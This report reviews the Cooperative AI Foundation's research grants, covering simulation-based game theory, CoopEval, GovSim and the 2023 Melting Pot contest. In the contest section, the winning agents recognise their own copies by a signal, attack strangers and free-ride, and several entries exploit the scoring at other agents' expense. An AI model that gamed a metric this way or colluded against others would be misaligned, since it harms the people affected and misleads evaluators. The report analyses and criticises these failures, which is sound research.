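By July 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) had published details of 17 research grants, worth about $3.7 million in total. It described the first twelve in December 2024 and added five more the following July. CAIF names a department only for Sophia Hatz, so the table gives each recipient's main field instead. A dash means there is no clear link between the grant and a published result, though the researchers may still have produced something.

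| Recipient | Institution and field | Amount | Years | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent Conitzer | Carnegie Mellon, computer science | $500,000 | 2021–25 | Game theory for agents that others can read or simulate |
| Jakob Foerster, Christian Schroeder de Witt | Oxford, computer science | £166,370 | 2021–23 | Methods for influencing how other agents learn |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | MIT, computer science | $134,175 | 2023–24 | The Melting Pot contest |
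| Akbir Khan | University College London, computer science | £10,000 | 2023 | Tests of the Oxford lab's approach in more complex games |
| Joseph Halpern | Cornell, computer science | $123,682 | 2023–25 | – |
| Wolfram Barfuss | Bonn, complexity science | €172,000 | 2023–25 | Paper on collective cooperation |
| Natasha Jaques, Sergey Levine | Washington and Berkeley, computer science | $450,000 | 2023–25 | Possibly a paper on modelling other minds |
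| Matthias Gerstgrasser, David Parkes | Harvard, computer science | $140,000 | 2024 | – |
| Ariel Procaccia | Harvard, computer science | $233,264 | 2024–25 | Voting methods for choosing how an AI system acts |
| Tobias Gerstenberg, Dorsa Sadigh | Stanford, psychology and computer science | $500,000 | 2024–25 | – |
| Mithun Chakraborty, Michael Wellman | Michigan, computer science | $347,424 | 2024–26 | – |
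| Max Kleiman-Weiner | Washington, cognitive science | $293,574 | 2024–26 | Simulation of a shared resource |
| Eugene Vinitsky | New York University, computer science | $150,974 | 2024–25 | – |
| Finale Doshi-Velez | Harvard, computer science | $213,707 | 2024–27 | – |
| Mia Taylor | Center on Long-Term Risk, AI safety | £74,344 | 2025–26 | – |
| Sophia Hatz | Uppsala, peace and conflict research | SEK 639,830 | 2025–26 | – |
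| SIPRI | Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | SEK 373,000 | 2025 | – |

The list has grown since then, and the blog of the Cooperative AI Foundation dates a newer edition to 20 April 2026.

Computer scientists hold 11 of the 17 grants and about two thirds of the money. A psychologist and a computer scientist share the Stanford grant. Complexity science, cognitive science and AI safety have one grant each. Peace research has two, totaling about $105,000, or 3% of the money. No grant went to someone whose main field is economics, although Conitzer, Parkes, Procaccia and Wellman all work on computational economics.

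### Carnegie Mellon and agents that others can read

CAIF's first major grant helped Conitzer set up the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon. When CAIF announced the grant, it said that its own founding donor, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, would give the lab another $3 million. CAIF supplied only a seventh of the announced money. The donor could have funded the whole lab directly, so FOCAL would probably exist without CAIF.

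An AI agent is a program, so someone else may be able to copy it, read its code or run it in advance to see what it will do. Game theorists usually assume that players can't inspect each other's reasoning. Conitzer's lab studies how such access changes the prospects for cooperation.

The simplest case is the Prisoner's Dilemma that Ana's and Ben's assistants faced. Suppose Ana gives hers the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect". If Ben uses the same program, both assistants cooperate and each user gets 1. If Ben changes his program to cheat, Ana's assistant detects the difference and defects, so he gets 0. The rule works for a single meeting between selfish users, but it's fragile, because one extra space in Ben's code would also end the cooperation.

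A more practical option is for Ana's assistant to run Ben's program and copy what it does. But if Ben's assistant does the same, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever reaches a decision. To prevent this, each assistant can cooperate immediately in, say, one run out of twenty. The chain of simulations then always ends in cooperation, and every assistant along the chain copies that choice.

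Simulation can help even if only one side can do it and has to pay for it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a trust game with the payoffs below. Ana's agent decides whether to invest with Ben's, and Ben's decides whether to share the return. Each cell lists Ana's points first.

| | Ben's agent shares | Ben's agent keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's agent invests** | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
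| **Ana's agent doesn't invest** | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

Ben's agent does better by keeping everything, whatever Ana's does. Ana's agent can work this out, so it doesn't invest, and both users get 4.

Now suppose Ana's agent can spend 0.4 points to run a copy of Ben's before it decides. If it always did this, Ben's agent would always share, so checking would waste points. But if Ana's agent stopped checking, Ben's would gain by cheating again. In equilibrium, Ana's agent checks five times out of eight and invests without checking the other three, while Ben's shares nine times out of ten. Ana averages 9 points and Ben 10, so both more than double what they had.

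Neither agent has to care about the other user for this to work. But it isn't guaranteed to work, because there is still an equilibrium in which Ana's agent never checks or invests and Ben's never shares. Being readable can also be a weakness. In Chicken, a driver who can see that the other car's program always swerves will drive straight.

Research on this subject began before the lab existed. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites a 2014 paper on programs that cooperate after proving facts about each other's code, and Conitzer and Yuan Deng published work on "disarmament games" in 2017 and 2018. The lab's contributions include *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), by Vojtěch Kovařík, Caspar Oesterheld and Conitzer, and a 2025 paper on simulating agents that behave randomly, which Sauerberg and Hammond helped write. The grant supported ideas Conitzer was already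 pursuing and gave more people time to work on them.

### What makes language models cooperate?

CoopEval tests whether changing the rules of a game makes language models cooperate. Emanuel Tewolde, a joint lead author, works at FOCAL. Conitzer supervised the project with Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto.

Tewolde and colleagues used four social dilemmas: the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trust game above, a three-player game about paying for a public good, and the Traveler's Dilemma. In the last, two players each name a price between $2 and $5. Both receive the lower price, but the player who named it gets a $2 bonus and the other pays a $2 penalty. If both name $5, each gets $5, but a player who names $4 instead gets $6. Each therefore has a reason to undercut the other, and if both reason carefully, they end up naming $2.

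The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. When the models played each dilemma once with no extra rules, all the recent ones defected almost every time. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated often, about half the time in three of the games. The recent models without reasoning defected too, although earlier researchers had linked this behavior to training models to reason.

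This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers had told every model to maximise its own points, and in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma a player does that by defecting. The baseline shows that the models can work out a simple game and act on it, but it is weak evidence of how they would behave for a user who also cares about other people. It does suggest that a platform can't rely on agents to cooperate of their own accord when their users want them to win.

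The researchers then added one of four mechanisms, or changes to the rules. The scores in the next table run from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates).

| Mechanism | How it works | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agents meet once | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | The same agents meet again | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, simple | Partners change, but each agent sees its partner's record | 0.32 | – |
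| Reputation, detailed | Agents also see the records of past partners | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | Agents can let a third party choose for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | Agents can agree to pay each other depending on what they do | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A contract works much like the clinic's cancellation fee, except that the money goes to the other party. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that if only one assistant defects, that assistant's user gives the other user 1 point. A lone defector's user then gets 0.5 instead of 1.5, and the other user gets 0.5 instead of losing 0.5. Each user is now better off if their assistant cooperates, whatever the other assistant does. A mediator can achieve the same result by promising to cooperate for both sides if both delegate the decision to it, and to defect for anyone who delegates alone.

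In theory, all four mechanisms can support full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if some outcome is better for every player than an equilibrium of the original game, each mechanism can make that outcome an equilibrium too. For repetition and reputation, this requires future meetings to be likely enough, and the reputation result also requires the detailed records. The differences in the table therefore reflect how well the models use each mechanism.

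The models struggled most with reputation. More information about past partners made things worse, and the models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. They also cooperated more when future rounds were less likely, which makes no sense for an agent protecting its reputation. Under repetition, cooperation hardly changed whether the chance of another round was 70%, 80% or 90%. This is easier to explain, because cooperation can last in this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma whenever that chance is at least 50%.

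Tewolde and colleagues calculated the last column from the match scores, by working out what would happen if users kept switching to the models that did best. The models didn't learn anything, and nobody designed a new one to exploit the rules, so the column is weaker evidence than it looks that competition would favour cooperative agents. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (2026), Tewolde warns that the ranking of the mechanisms is also provisional, because his team tried only one or two versions of each. Reputations might work much better if they were presented differently.

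FOCAL's earlier theory is only indirectly connected to these tests. None of the four mechanisms lets an agent read or simulate another, and Tewolde and colleagues leave "open-source game playing" for future work. The closest link is the Cape Town experiment by Kundu and colleagues on whether models cooperate with similar partners. Tewolde explains that the experiment builds on a 2023 paper on similarity by Oesterheld, Conitzer, Foerster and others.

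In the CoopEval paper, Tewolde and Conitzer thank CAIF, CAIF's founding donor and a fund of the investor Jaan Tallinn for their support. Tewolde also had a CAIF PhD fellowship, and the foundation helped fund the Toronto team. The paper came out in April 2026, after the FOCAL grant's end date, so the fellowship and later support probably contributed as much to it as the original $500,000.

### Oxford and opponent shaping

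CAIF's other early grant helped FLAIR, Jakob Foerster's new lab at Oxford, hire its first postdoctoral researcher, Christian Schroeder de Witt. Much of the lab's work on cooperation is about opponent shaping, in which an agent takes into account that its partner is also learning and tries to influence what the partner learns.

Suppose Ana's and Ben's assistants play their Prisoner's Dilemma many times. Ana's assistant always defects after Ben's defects, and cooperates with probability *p* after Ben's cooperates. Each time Ben's assistant cooperates, Ben loses 0.5 points in that round and gains an average of 1.5*p* in the next. If *p* is above one third and Ben's assistant gives the next round the same weight as the current one, it will learn to cooperate, even though it had no initial preference for cooperating.

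Ana can choose how generous to be. With *p* = 1, both users get 1 point per round. With *p* = ½, Ben's assistant still learns to cooperate, because the alternative is 0, but Ben gets only 0.25 per round while Ana gets 1.25. Ana can therefore use the same skill to teach a partner to cooperate or to exploit it as far as it will tolerate, much as she could use her locked account to back a promise or a threat, though a partner that can shape her assistant's learning in return is harder to exploit.

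Foerster had been working on this before CAIF existed, and he and his colleagues published *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* in 2018. The grant's clearest product is *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), by Chris Lu, Timon Willi, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster. "Model-free" means the agent finds out by trial and error how its behaviour changes its partner's, so it doesn't need the equations behind the partner's learning. CAIF published a blog post about the method in October 2022. The paper's link to the grant is more direct than for most of the papers here, because one of its authors held the post that the grant was meant to support.

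The following year, CAIF gave Akbir Khan, a PhD student at University College London, £10,000 to test existing shaping methods with new learners and in more complex games. Related but independent work adapted some scenarios from Melting Pot, the test suite behind CAIF's first contest, to need less computing power, so that researchers without large budgets could use them. According to CAIF, Khan is now at Anthropic and is one of the foundation's affiliates.

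### GovSim and the lake that can run out of fish

The best-documented result of any grant is GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation). Piatti, Jin and colleagues built it for *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) to test whether language models can share a resource without destroying it. Kleiman-Weiner, who received the grant, was one of the paper's three joint lead authors.

In its main scenario, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent decides privately how much to catch. The simulation then reveals all the catches, and the agents discuss them in ordinary language. The remaining fish double in number, up to the limit of 100 tons. If fewer than five tons are left, the stock collapses permanently.

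The five agents can safely take 50 tons a month between them, or 10 each, which gives each agent 120 tons over a year. If they take 12 each instead, the stock falls from 100 tons to 40 and recovers to 80, then falls to 20 and recovers to 40. In the third month they empty the lake, and each finishes with 32 tons. So even an entirely selfish agent has good reason to fish less, as long as it can trust the others to do the same.

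Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in this scenario and five times in each of two similar ones, about sheep on a pasture and pollution in a river. All five agents in a run used the same model. The researchers counted a run as a success if the resource lasted 12 months.

| Model | Successful runs out of 15 | Average survival in months |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 (53.3%) | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 (46.7%) | 6.9 |
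| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 (40%) | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 (20%) | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 1 (6.7%) | 3.9 |
| Eight other models | 0 | 1.0 to 1.8 |

With only 15 runs each, the order of the top three models could easily be due to chance. The gap between them and the weakest models is too large to be due to chance, since most of the weakest models destroyed the resource almost immediately.

The researchers traced much of this failure to poor foresight. In a separate test, models had to work out a safe catch by guessing what the others would take. Accuracy on this test explained 82% of the variation in survival time between models. When the researchers stopped the four best models from communicating, overfishing rose by 22%. They also added a greedy newcomer to a group of four GPT-4o agents that had already had three months to agree on their catches. The success rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, although in some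 runs the group persuaded the newcomer to take less.

Another experiment drew on the familiar moral question "What if everybody does that?" The researchers told each agent that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Across the models tested, this lengthened survival by an average of four months. The researchers present this as a benefit of moral reasoning, but some of the improvement may have come from the safe limit, which the added sentence supplied and many models had failed to calculate. Testing a sentence that asked the moral question without giving the limit would help separate the two explanations.

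These success rates are for models released by mid-2024, so they are a poor guide to the agents people use now. Newer models are better at arithmetic, which should help. But a model that foresees how to save the lake could still choose to leave the work to others. Tewolde cites Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models tended to become free-riders in repeated public goods games.

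GovSim is free to use, and other researchers have used it. Few of CAIF's grants have produced something that outsiders so clearly use. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) repeats the set-up with five agents and three scenarios, including the sentence about everyone taking too much. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) places agents in a GovSim commons to study how they govern themselves, and cites another project in which language-model agents elect leaders.

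Piatti and colleagues thank CAIF in the paper, along with German, Swiss and American public funders and the Hasler Foundation. The grant started in 2024, and the paper first went online in April of that year. A simulation with three scenarios and more than a dozen models takes months to prepare, so the work had very likely begun before the grant started. CAIF's description of the grant even names GovSim as an example of what it would support. But the money may have paid for later versions. The researchers' best-known result uses GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, so they must have added it after the first version.

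### One policy for people who disagree

Ariel Procaccia's project was about what an AI system should do when it serves several people who want different things, whereas alignment researchers often study how a system can learn what one person wants. The task is to choose one policy, a plan for what the system will do in every situation, for the whole group.

Suppose an AI system manages a garden that Ana and Ben share. Policy X is worth 10 to Ana and 1 to Ben, while policy Y is worth 5 to each.

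| | Ana | Ben | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| Policy Y | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |

The system chooses X if it adds up the values and Y if it multiplies them. Economists call the product Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash. It favours balanced outcomes, because a very low value for one person lowers the product sharply.

Another technical advantage of the product is that nobody has to decide how to compare Ana's feelings with Ben's. The system learns what they want by watching what they do, and their behaviour doesn't show whether one of Ben's points means as much as one of Ana's. If we double Ben's numbers, X is worth 10 to Ana and 2 to Ben, and Y is worth 5 to Ana and 10 to Ben. The sums are now 12 and 15, so a system that uses the sum switches from X to Y although nobody's wishes have changed. The products double to 20 and 50, so a system that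 uses the product still chooses Y.

Voting avoids it too, because a ranking contains no numbers. But an AI system can have infinitely many policies, since it can mix its actions in any proportion, and nobody can rank an infinite list. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) solve this by describing each policy by how often the system takes each action in each situation. All the possible policies then form a many-sided geometric shape, with each policy a point in it. They measure how much Ana likes a policy by the share of the shape's volume that consists of policies she likes less.

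In the garden, let a policy be the share of time the system spends on flowers, with the rest going to vegetables. The shape is then a line from 0 to 1. Ana wants only flowers, so she prefers a policy of 0.7 to 70% of the alternatives. Ben wants only vegetables, so he prefers it to 30% of them. If the system makes the less satisfied person's percentage as high as possible, it will choose 0.5. If a third person who also wants only flowers joins them and the system maximizes the sum of the three percentages, it will spend all its time on flowers. The method can make voting workable, but somebody still has to choose the voting rule, which determines how much the majority's preferences outweigh the minority's.

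Alamdari and colleagues show that several established voting rules work in this setting, including approval voting and the Borda count, which gives an option a point for every alternative that a voter ranks below it. These results belong to the voting half of the project. CAIF's description also promised work on Nash welfare and an assessment of how people judge the behaviour the system chooses. That assessment would be especially useful because a mathematically fair rule can still select behaviour that nobody likes.

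The paper is clearly connected to the grant, since it has the same title and came out in the grant's first year. It is harder to judge how much difference the grant made, because Procaccia was already known for research on voting and fair division when he spoke at CAIF's workshop in 2021. The new element was applying this kind of research to AI policies. That suits a CAIF grant well, since it uses ideas that economists and computer scientists had already developed for human groups.

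### Cooperation that nobody designed

Wolfram Barfuss asks when learning agents start to cooperate without being programmed to. He takes his approach from complexity science, the study of systems, such as ecosystems and financial markets, whose overall behaviour is hard to predict from their parts.

Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents share another lake. An agent that shows restraint earns 1 point a month, and one that overfishes earns 1.5. In any month when at least one agent overfishes, the lake collapses with probability *q* and never yields anything again. Each agent values a point next month at a fraction *d* of a point this month.

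If Ben's agent shows restraint, Ana's agent does best to show restraint too when *d* is above 1/(1 + 2*q*). That means *d* must be above about 0.83 if the risk of collapse, *q*, is 10%, but only above 0.5 if the risk is 50%. If Ben's agent overfishes every month, the risk of collapse is there whatever Ana's agent does, so it may as well overfish too.

Both patterns can therefore last. Two agents that learn only from their own catch may end up in either one, depending on how they start and how they adjust. Between the two patterns is a tipping point, where a small change in early behaviour decides whether the lake survives. Researchers could look for it by running the simulation thousands of times, but with many agents this is slow, and the results are hard to interpret. Barfuss instead averages out the randomness in learning, so that he can describe the learning with equations and study them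 as a physicist studies a moving fluid.

He had developed this method well before his grant began in 2023. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites a 2019 paper on it by Barfuss, Jonathan Donges and Jürgen Kurths. Another of his earlier papers, *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy*, deals with collective action under the threat of collapse, much like the example above. The grant let him apply the method to large groups and study how the group and each agent's willingness to cooperate affect each other.

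CAIF listed only one output, the paper *Collective Cooperative Intelligence*, which it described in December 2024 as forthcoming in the American science journal *PNAS*. Barfuss's co-authors included Jessica Flack and Christian Hilbe, who study collective behaviour and the evolution of cooperation, and Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind. Lewis Hammond of CAIF was also a co-author, so the foundation contributed to the research as well as funding it.

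This may be CAIF's best example of field-building, because Barfuss, the only newcomer among the speakers in its 2022 seminars, later won a grant for the subject of his talk. He would very likely have kept studying cooperation without CAIF, but it is less likely that he would have written this paper with the same mix of complexity scientists and AI researchers.

### Grants without a clear result

Nine of the 17 grants, worth about $1.7 million, have no clear output in the table. This isn't surprising for four of them, since Doshi-Velez's project runs until 2027 and three others were due to end in 2026. Tilli warned in March 2025 that many funded projects had not yet finished. The other five were due to end by 2025, but papers can take a year or two to appear after that, and authors don't always mention every grant.

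The largest of the five is the $500,000 grant to Gerstenberg and Sadigh at Stanford. They planned to show people scenes in which one agent helps or hinders another, and to ask these people what they thought had happened. They hypothesised that people judge such scenes by considering what would have happened without the agent and what its actions reveal about its intentions. A good model of these judgements would be useful, because an AI system's actions may look obstructive to the person it's working with even when they are meant to help. The grant is also the only one that brings psychology and computer science together in one team, so its results would be good evidence on whether CAIF can make such collaborations work.

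Halpern's project at Cornell was to define what it means for a group of agents to share an intention. At Harvard, Gerstgrasser and Parkes set out to study games in which a leader commits first to a strategy chosen to make the others cooperate. Vinitsky wanted agents to learn the habits of an unfamiliar team after only a few interactions. SIPRI was to examine the risks that interacting AI agents pose to international security, mainly to inform diplomats, so a briefing might be a better measure of the project's success than a journal article.

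Some papers cannot be matched to a particular grant. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) thanks CAIF, eight other companies, foundations and programmes, and two American defence research bodies. Jaques and Kleiman-Weiner each have a CAIF grant, and the paper also thanks colleagues in both of their labs. It could count towards either grant, or both, and with so many funders it might well have appeared without CAIF's money.

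## What did the 2023 Melting Pot contest measure?

CAIF gave Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT a $134,175 grant for a contest rather than a research project. MIT researchers ran it at NeurIPS 2023 with colleagues from Google DeepMind and CAIF. Entrants built agents to play mixed-motive games with unfamiliar agents. The winning team wrote its agents' rules by hand, and in one game those agents used a signal to recognise each other and attacked everyone else. The result was awkward for a contest about cooperation, and the organisers have openly discussed why it happened.

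### Why test agents among strangers?

Melting Pot is a set of simulated worlds that DeepMind released in 2021 for testing multi-agent reinforcement learning. Agents that train together can learn to work well with each other but with nobody else. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a company that makes self-driving cars. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, and the share could change overnight if a competitor recalled its cars. In either case, the company's cars have to cope with unfamiliar drivers.

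To recreate this situation, Melting Pot separates each world from its inhabitants. The world, called the substrate, consists of the map, the objects and the rules. Researchers can train their agents in it for as long as they like. For the test, they put these agents, called focal agents, into the same substrate with a background population of agents that DeepMind trained in advance. The focal agents have never met this population and can't learn during the test. A substrate and a background population together make a scenario.

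A scenario is in resident mode if focal agents are the majority and in visitor mode if they are the minority. In a seven-player game, resident mode might put six focal agents with one visitor who lets the others do all the work, and visitor mode might put one focal agent with six strangers who take turns. An agent may do well in one mode and badly in the other. For example, an agent that overfishes a lake does little damage if it is the only one, but seven such agents will empty the lake.

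The main score is the average reward of the focal agents, excluding the background population. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), which expanded the suite to over 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, explains that the total reward of all players wouldn't work as a score for every game, because in a zero-sum game it is always zero. Both groups of designers also suggested measuring the background population's reward, since harm to these agents might indicate how the focal agents would affect people. The contest organisers didn't use this second measure in their ranking.

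### Four games

The organisers chose four substrates. Agents see only part of the map, as coloured pixels, and can't communicate except through what they do.

| Substrate | Players | The problem | Some of the strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix | 8 | Agents collect red or green items, which decide whether they defect or cooperate when they meet | Agents that cooperate until a partner defects once, then always defect |
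| Clean Up | 7 | Apples grow only if somebody cleans the river, but only eating apples earns a reward | Agents that clean only if others do |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | The most common colour of berry ripens fastest, but agents prefer different colours | A population that always plants green |
| Territory: Rooms | 9 | Agents earn rewards by claiming walls, and can break into other rooms and eliminate their owners | Aggressors, and agents that do nothing |

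The designers gave a stranger a particular character by rewarding it for specific events, such as cleaning, and then combining several learned behaviours with a short script. They ran each candidate 10 to 30 times and rejected those that didn't behave as intended.

### From 117 teams to 23

AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning contests, hosted the contest. From 31 August 2023, teams could test their agents on 22 public scenarios, with up to two submissions a day. For ten days in November they also received scores on 12 hidden scenarios. Each team then chose up to three of its submissions. The organisers ran these on 51 hidden scenarios and counted the team's best result. AIcrowd lists prizes of $5,000, $3,000 and $2,000, plus up to $50,000 in computing credits and $10,000 in travel grants.

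The Cooperative AI Foundation reports 672 submissions from 117 teams, but *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024), the organisers' report, counts 73 teams in the development phase and 23 in both the practice phase and the final. Neither source explains the difference between 117 and 73; the other 44 teams may have sent only entries that failed to run. About one in five of the 117 teams reached the final, and the grant works out at roughly $200 per submission or $5,800 per finalist.

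Trivedi and colleagues also mention "over 600 participants". That would average more than five people per team, although AIcrowd at first limited teams to five. The figure may include people who signed up but never entered, or it may be a count of submissions.

Teams had already had feedback on 12 of the 51 hidden scenarios used in the final test, because the practice scenarios came from the same set. The organisers later suspected that the rest were also too similar to the public scenarios.

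### How the scoring worked

Rewards in one game may run into the hundreds and in another stay below ten, so the organisers converted them to a common scale:

score = (entry's reward − worst baseline) ÷ (best baseline − worst baseline)

The baselines were existing agents, most of them built with standard learning algorithms. If the worst baseline earns 20 points in a scenario and the best earns 120, a new entry that earns 145 scores (145 − 20) ÷ (120 − 20) = 1.25. A score above 1 means the entry beat the best baseline, and a score below 0 means it did worse than the worst one.

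The score also depends on how far apart the baselines are. If the worst baseline had earned 100 instead of 20, the same entry would have scored 2.25, even though it would still have beaten the best baseline by only 25 points.

The organisers averaged the scores within each substrate and then across the four. A team that scored 2.0, 1.6, 0.4 and 0.4 would therefore finish with 1.1, ahead of a team that scored 1.05 in every substrate. According to Trivedi and colleagues, the top two teams had similarly uneven results, doing extremely well in a few substrates and very badly in others.

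### The winner's rules

Eight of the 23 finalists beat the best baseline. Team Marlshmallows won without training its agents. The team wrote a separate set of rules for each game, watched the agents play and corrected whatever went wrong.

In Clean Up, the agents first line up along a wall. After 35 steps, the two nearest the water start cleaning, and the rest of the line eats apples for the whole game. The cleaners stop once they have seen two or three other players in the water, so they leave the work to any strangers willing to do it.

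In Territory, each agent begins with a fixed routine of turning and firing a beam that claims walls. If a neighbour doesn't do the same, the agent treats it as a stranger, taking its walls and attacking it when it comes within reach. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents prefer to collect red items, which stand for defection.

The signal in Territory is a practical version of the rule Ana could give her assistant, to cooperate only with an identical program. The rule works well between two copies, but in a mixed population it protects the copies while everyone else remains a target.

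The scoring rule rewarded focal agents for gains made at the expense of background agents, even when the group's total fell. Suppose two focal agents and one background agent equally share territory worth 90 points, so each gets 30. If the focal agents eliminate the background agent and the fight destroys 10 points, they get 40 each. The total falls from 90 to 80, but the focal agents' score rises by a third. Trivedi and colleagues describe a video in which two focal agents killed the only background agent and then shared the territory. They also report that in Clean Up, focal agents started cleaning so that background agents would join in, and then left to eat.

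CAIF's definition of cooperative intelligence includes social welfare, but the score covered only how well the focal agents did for themselves. The organisers had tried to bring in social welfare by choosing scenarios in which agents could do well for themselves and for the group. CAIF's call for entries, *Cooperative AI Contest*, went further and claimed that agents "must engage in cooperative behaviour" to earn a high return. Cooperation turned out to be only one way to earn a high return.

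### Were the learned entries more cooperative?

Trivedi and colleagues compared what focal and background agents earned, and found that high-scoring teams often left the background agents badly off. The problem was worst among hand-written entries. The researchers admit they had expected only trained agents, which they assumed would not exploit the difference between the two groups.

They describe five entries in detail.

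| Team | Method | Prisoner's Dilemma | Territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlshmallows (winner) | Hand-written rules | Prefers to defect | Identifies strangers by a signal and attacks them |
| monkey_king | Hand-written rules | Cooperates, but defects after repeated defections | Guards its own room, then starts to invade others from step 200 |
| rookie | Learning, with some hand-written strategies | Each agent always cooperates or always defects | Identifies strangers by how they colour walls, then takes their territory |
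| Tess-v1 | Learning, with custom rewards | Large reward for cooperating | Rewards for claiming walls and for killing |
| MeltingTeam | Learning, with custom rewards | Reward only when both sides cooperate | Trains in stages, with a reward for shooting others |

Not all the hand-written entries were ruthless, and some learned ones were aggressive. In Territory, both teams that relied on custom rewards taught their agents that attacking was worthwhile. MeltingTeam also thought the ideal plan for the Prisoner's Dilemma was to cooperate with its own agents and defect against strangers. It trained its agents to cooperate with everyone instead, because they couldn't easily use the pixels to tell the two groups apart and the team ran out of time to solve this. The milder behaviour of some learned agents may therefore have come from a lack of skill rather than better aims. A stronger learning method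 could have produced the same attacks on strangers.

It is also hard to say how much the contest advanced machine learning. Trivedi and colleagues see the learned entries' results as real progress, and several of those entries beat the earlier baseline algorithms. But the baselines used general methods, while most of the entries they describe had rewards or rules made for each of the four games. The organisers think that the hand-written rules did so well because the games were easy to understand, and that trained agents might have the advantage in more complicated ones.

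With hindsight, the organizers would have ranked teams on each substrate separately and used more than one measure of social welfare. They applied the first lessons to the 2024 contest, which used agents based on language models and was run by many of the same people.

### Looking behind the score

Two years later, in *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the abilities behind the results. All five had also worked on the organisers' report, so they were examining their own contest. Their data cover 26 entries from 12 of the 23 finalist teams.

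The analysis used a method called Measurement Layouts. For each of the 51 scenarios, the organisers had marked which of 16 demands it makes on an agent, such as following a convention or returning a favour. If an entry's score drops whenever a particular demand is present, the entry probably lacks the matching ability.

"Partner choice", "time pressure" and "ostracism" all applied to exactly the same scenarios, and "teaching" and "sanctioning" also matched each other, so the researchers kept one label from each group. They also dropped labels associated with higher scores, because a demand should make a task harder. That left seven labels.

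The model assigns each entry seven abilities between 0 and 1, plus a "base chance" that replaces any ability the scenario doesn't demand. It multiplies the resulting seven numbers to predict a score, which also runs from 0 to 1. The winner's best entry has a base chance of 0.837, so its predicted score in a scenario that demands none of the abilities is 0.837⁷, or about 0.29. Its ability to follow conventions is 0.57, so if a scenario demands only that ability, the prediction falls to 0.837⁶ × 0.57, or about 0.20.

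Because the model multiplies its terms, a high ability can't make up for a low one. Small differences in base chance also affect the prediction more than they seem to. One of the weakest entries had a base chance of 0.743, which gives a prediction of about 0.12 with no demands, less than half the winner's.

Tešić and colleagues published estimates for all 26 entries but drew conclusions only from entries whose scores the model predicted reasonably well. The table compares the winner's best entry with one from Team 4, which finished lower.

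| | Winner | Team 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting a population of strangers | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Following conventions | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Reciprocity | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Dealing with prosocial newcomers | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Base chance | 0.84 | 0.81 |

The ranges of plausible values overlap for newcomers but not for the other rows. The winner was an excellent visitor, earning a lot when strangers were the majority, but it was much weaker where agents had to return favours. Across the entries, the researchers found that higher scores sometimes went with stronger prosocial abilities and sometimes with weaker ones. More consistently, top entries had higher base chances, meaning that they did especially well in scenarios that required no prosocial abilities. This was true of several learned entries as well as the winner's hand-written one. The researchers think it plausible that these teams gained much of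 their lead by exploiting a weakness in the test.

### How far can the re-analysis be trusted?

The researchers checked the model's predictions against scores they had set aside. For most entries, the model was more accurate than guessing the entry's average score. Two standard machine-learning methods, XGBoost and tabPFN, were slightly more accurate still, but they don't estimate abilities, so they can't be used to explain why an entry did well or badly.

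The researchers counted a prediction as reasonable if the model explained more than 25% of the variation in an entry's scores. This was a low threshold, and the model still fell short of it for several entries. The test was also easier than predicting results in a new setting. The researchers averaged the scores over blocks of five games and split these blocks at random into a training set and a test set, apparently without keeping each scenario's blocks together, so the model was mostly predicting further games in scenarios already in its training data.

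The finding about base chances is weaker than it first appears. The researchers kept only the labels that went with lower scores, so entries would tend to do better without them. And because most scenarios have few of these labels, the base chance supplies most of the seven numbers. Any entry that scores well overall will tend to get a high base chance, whether it exploited the test or was good at the games. Tešić and colleagues acknowledge that general competence could explain the pattern. The winner's low estimate for reciprocity is better evidence, and the strangers' poor rewards and the videos of attacks are better still, because they show directly what the agents did.

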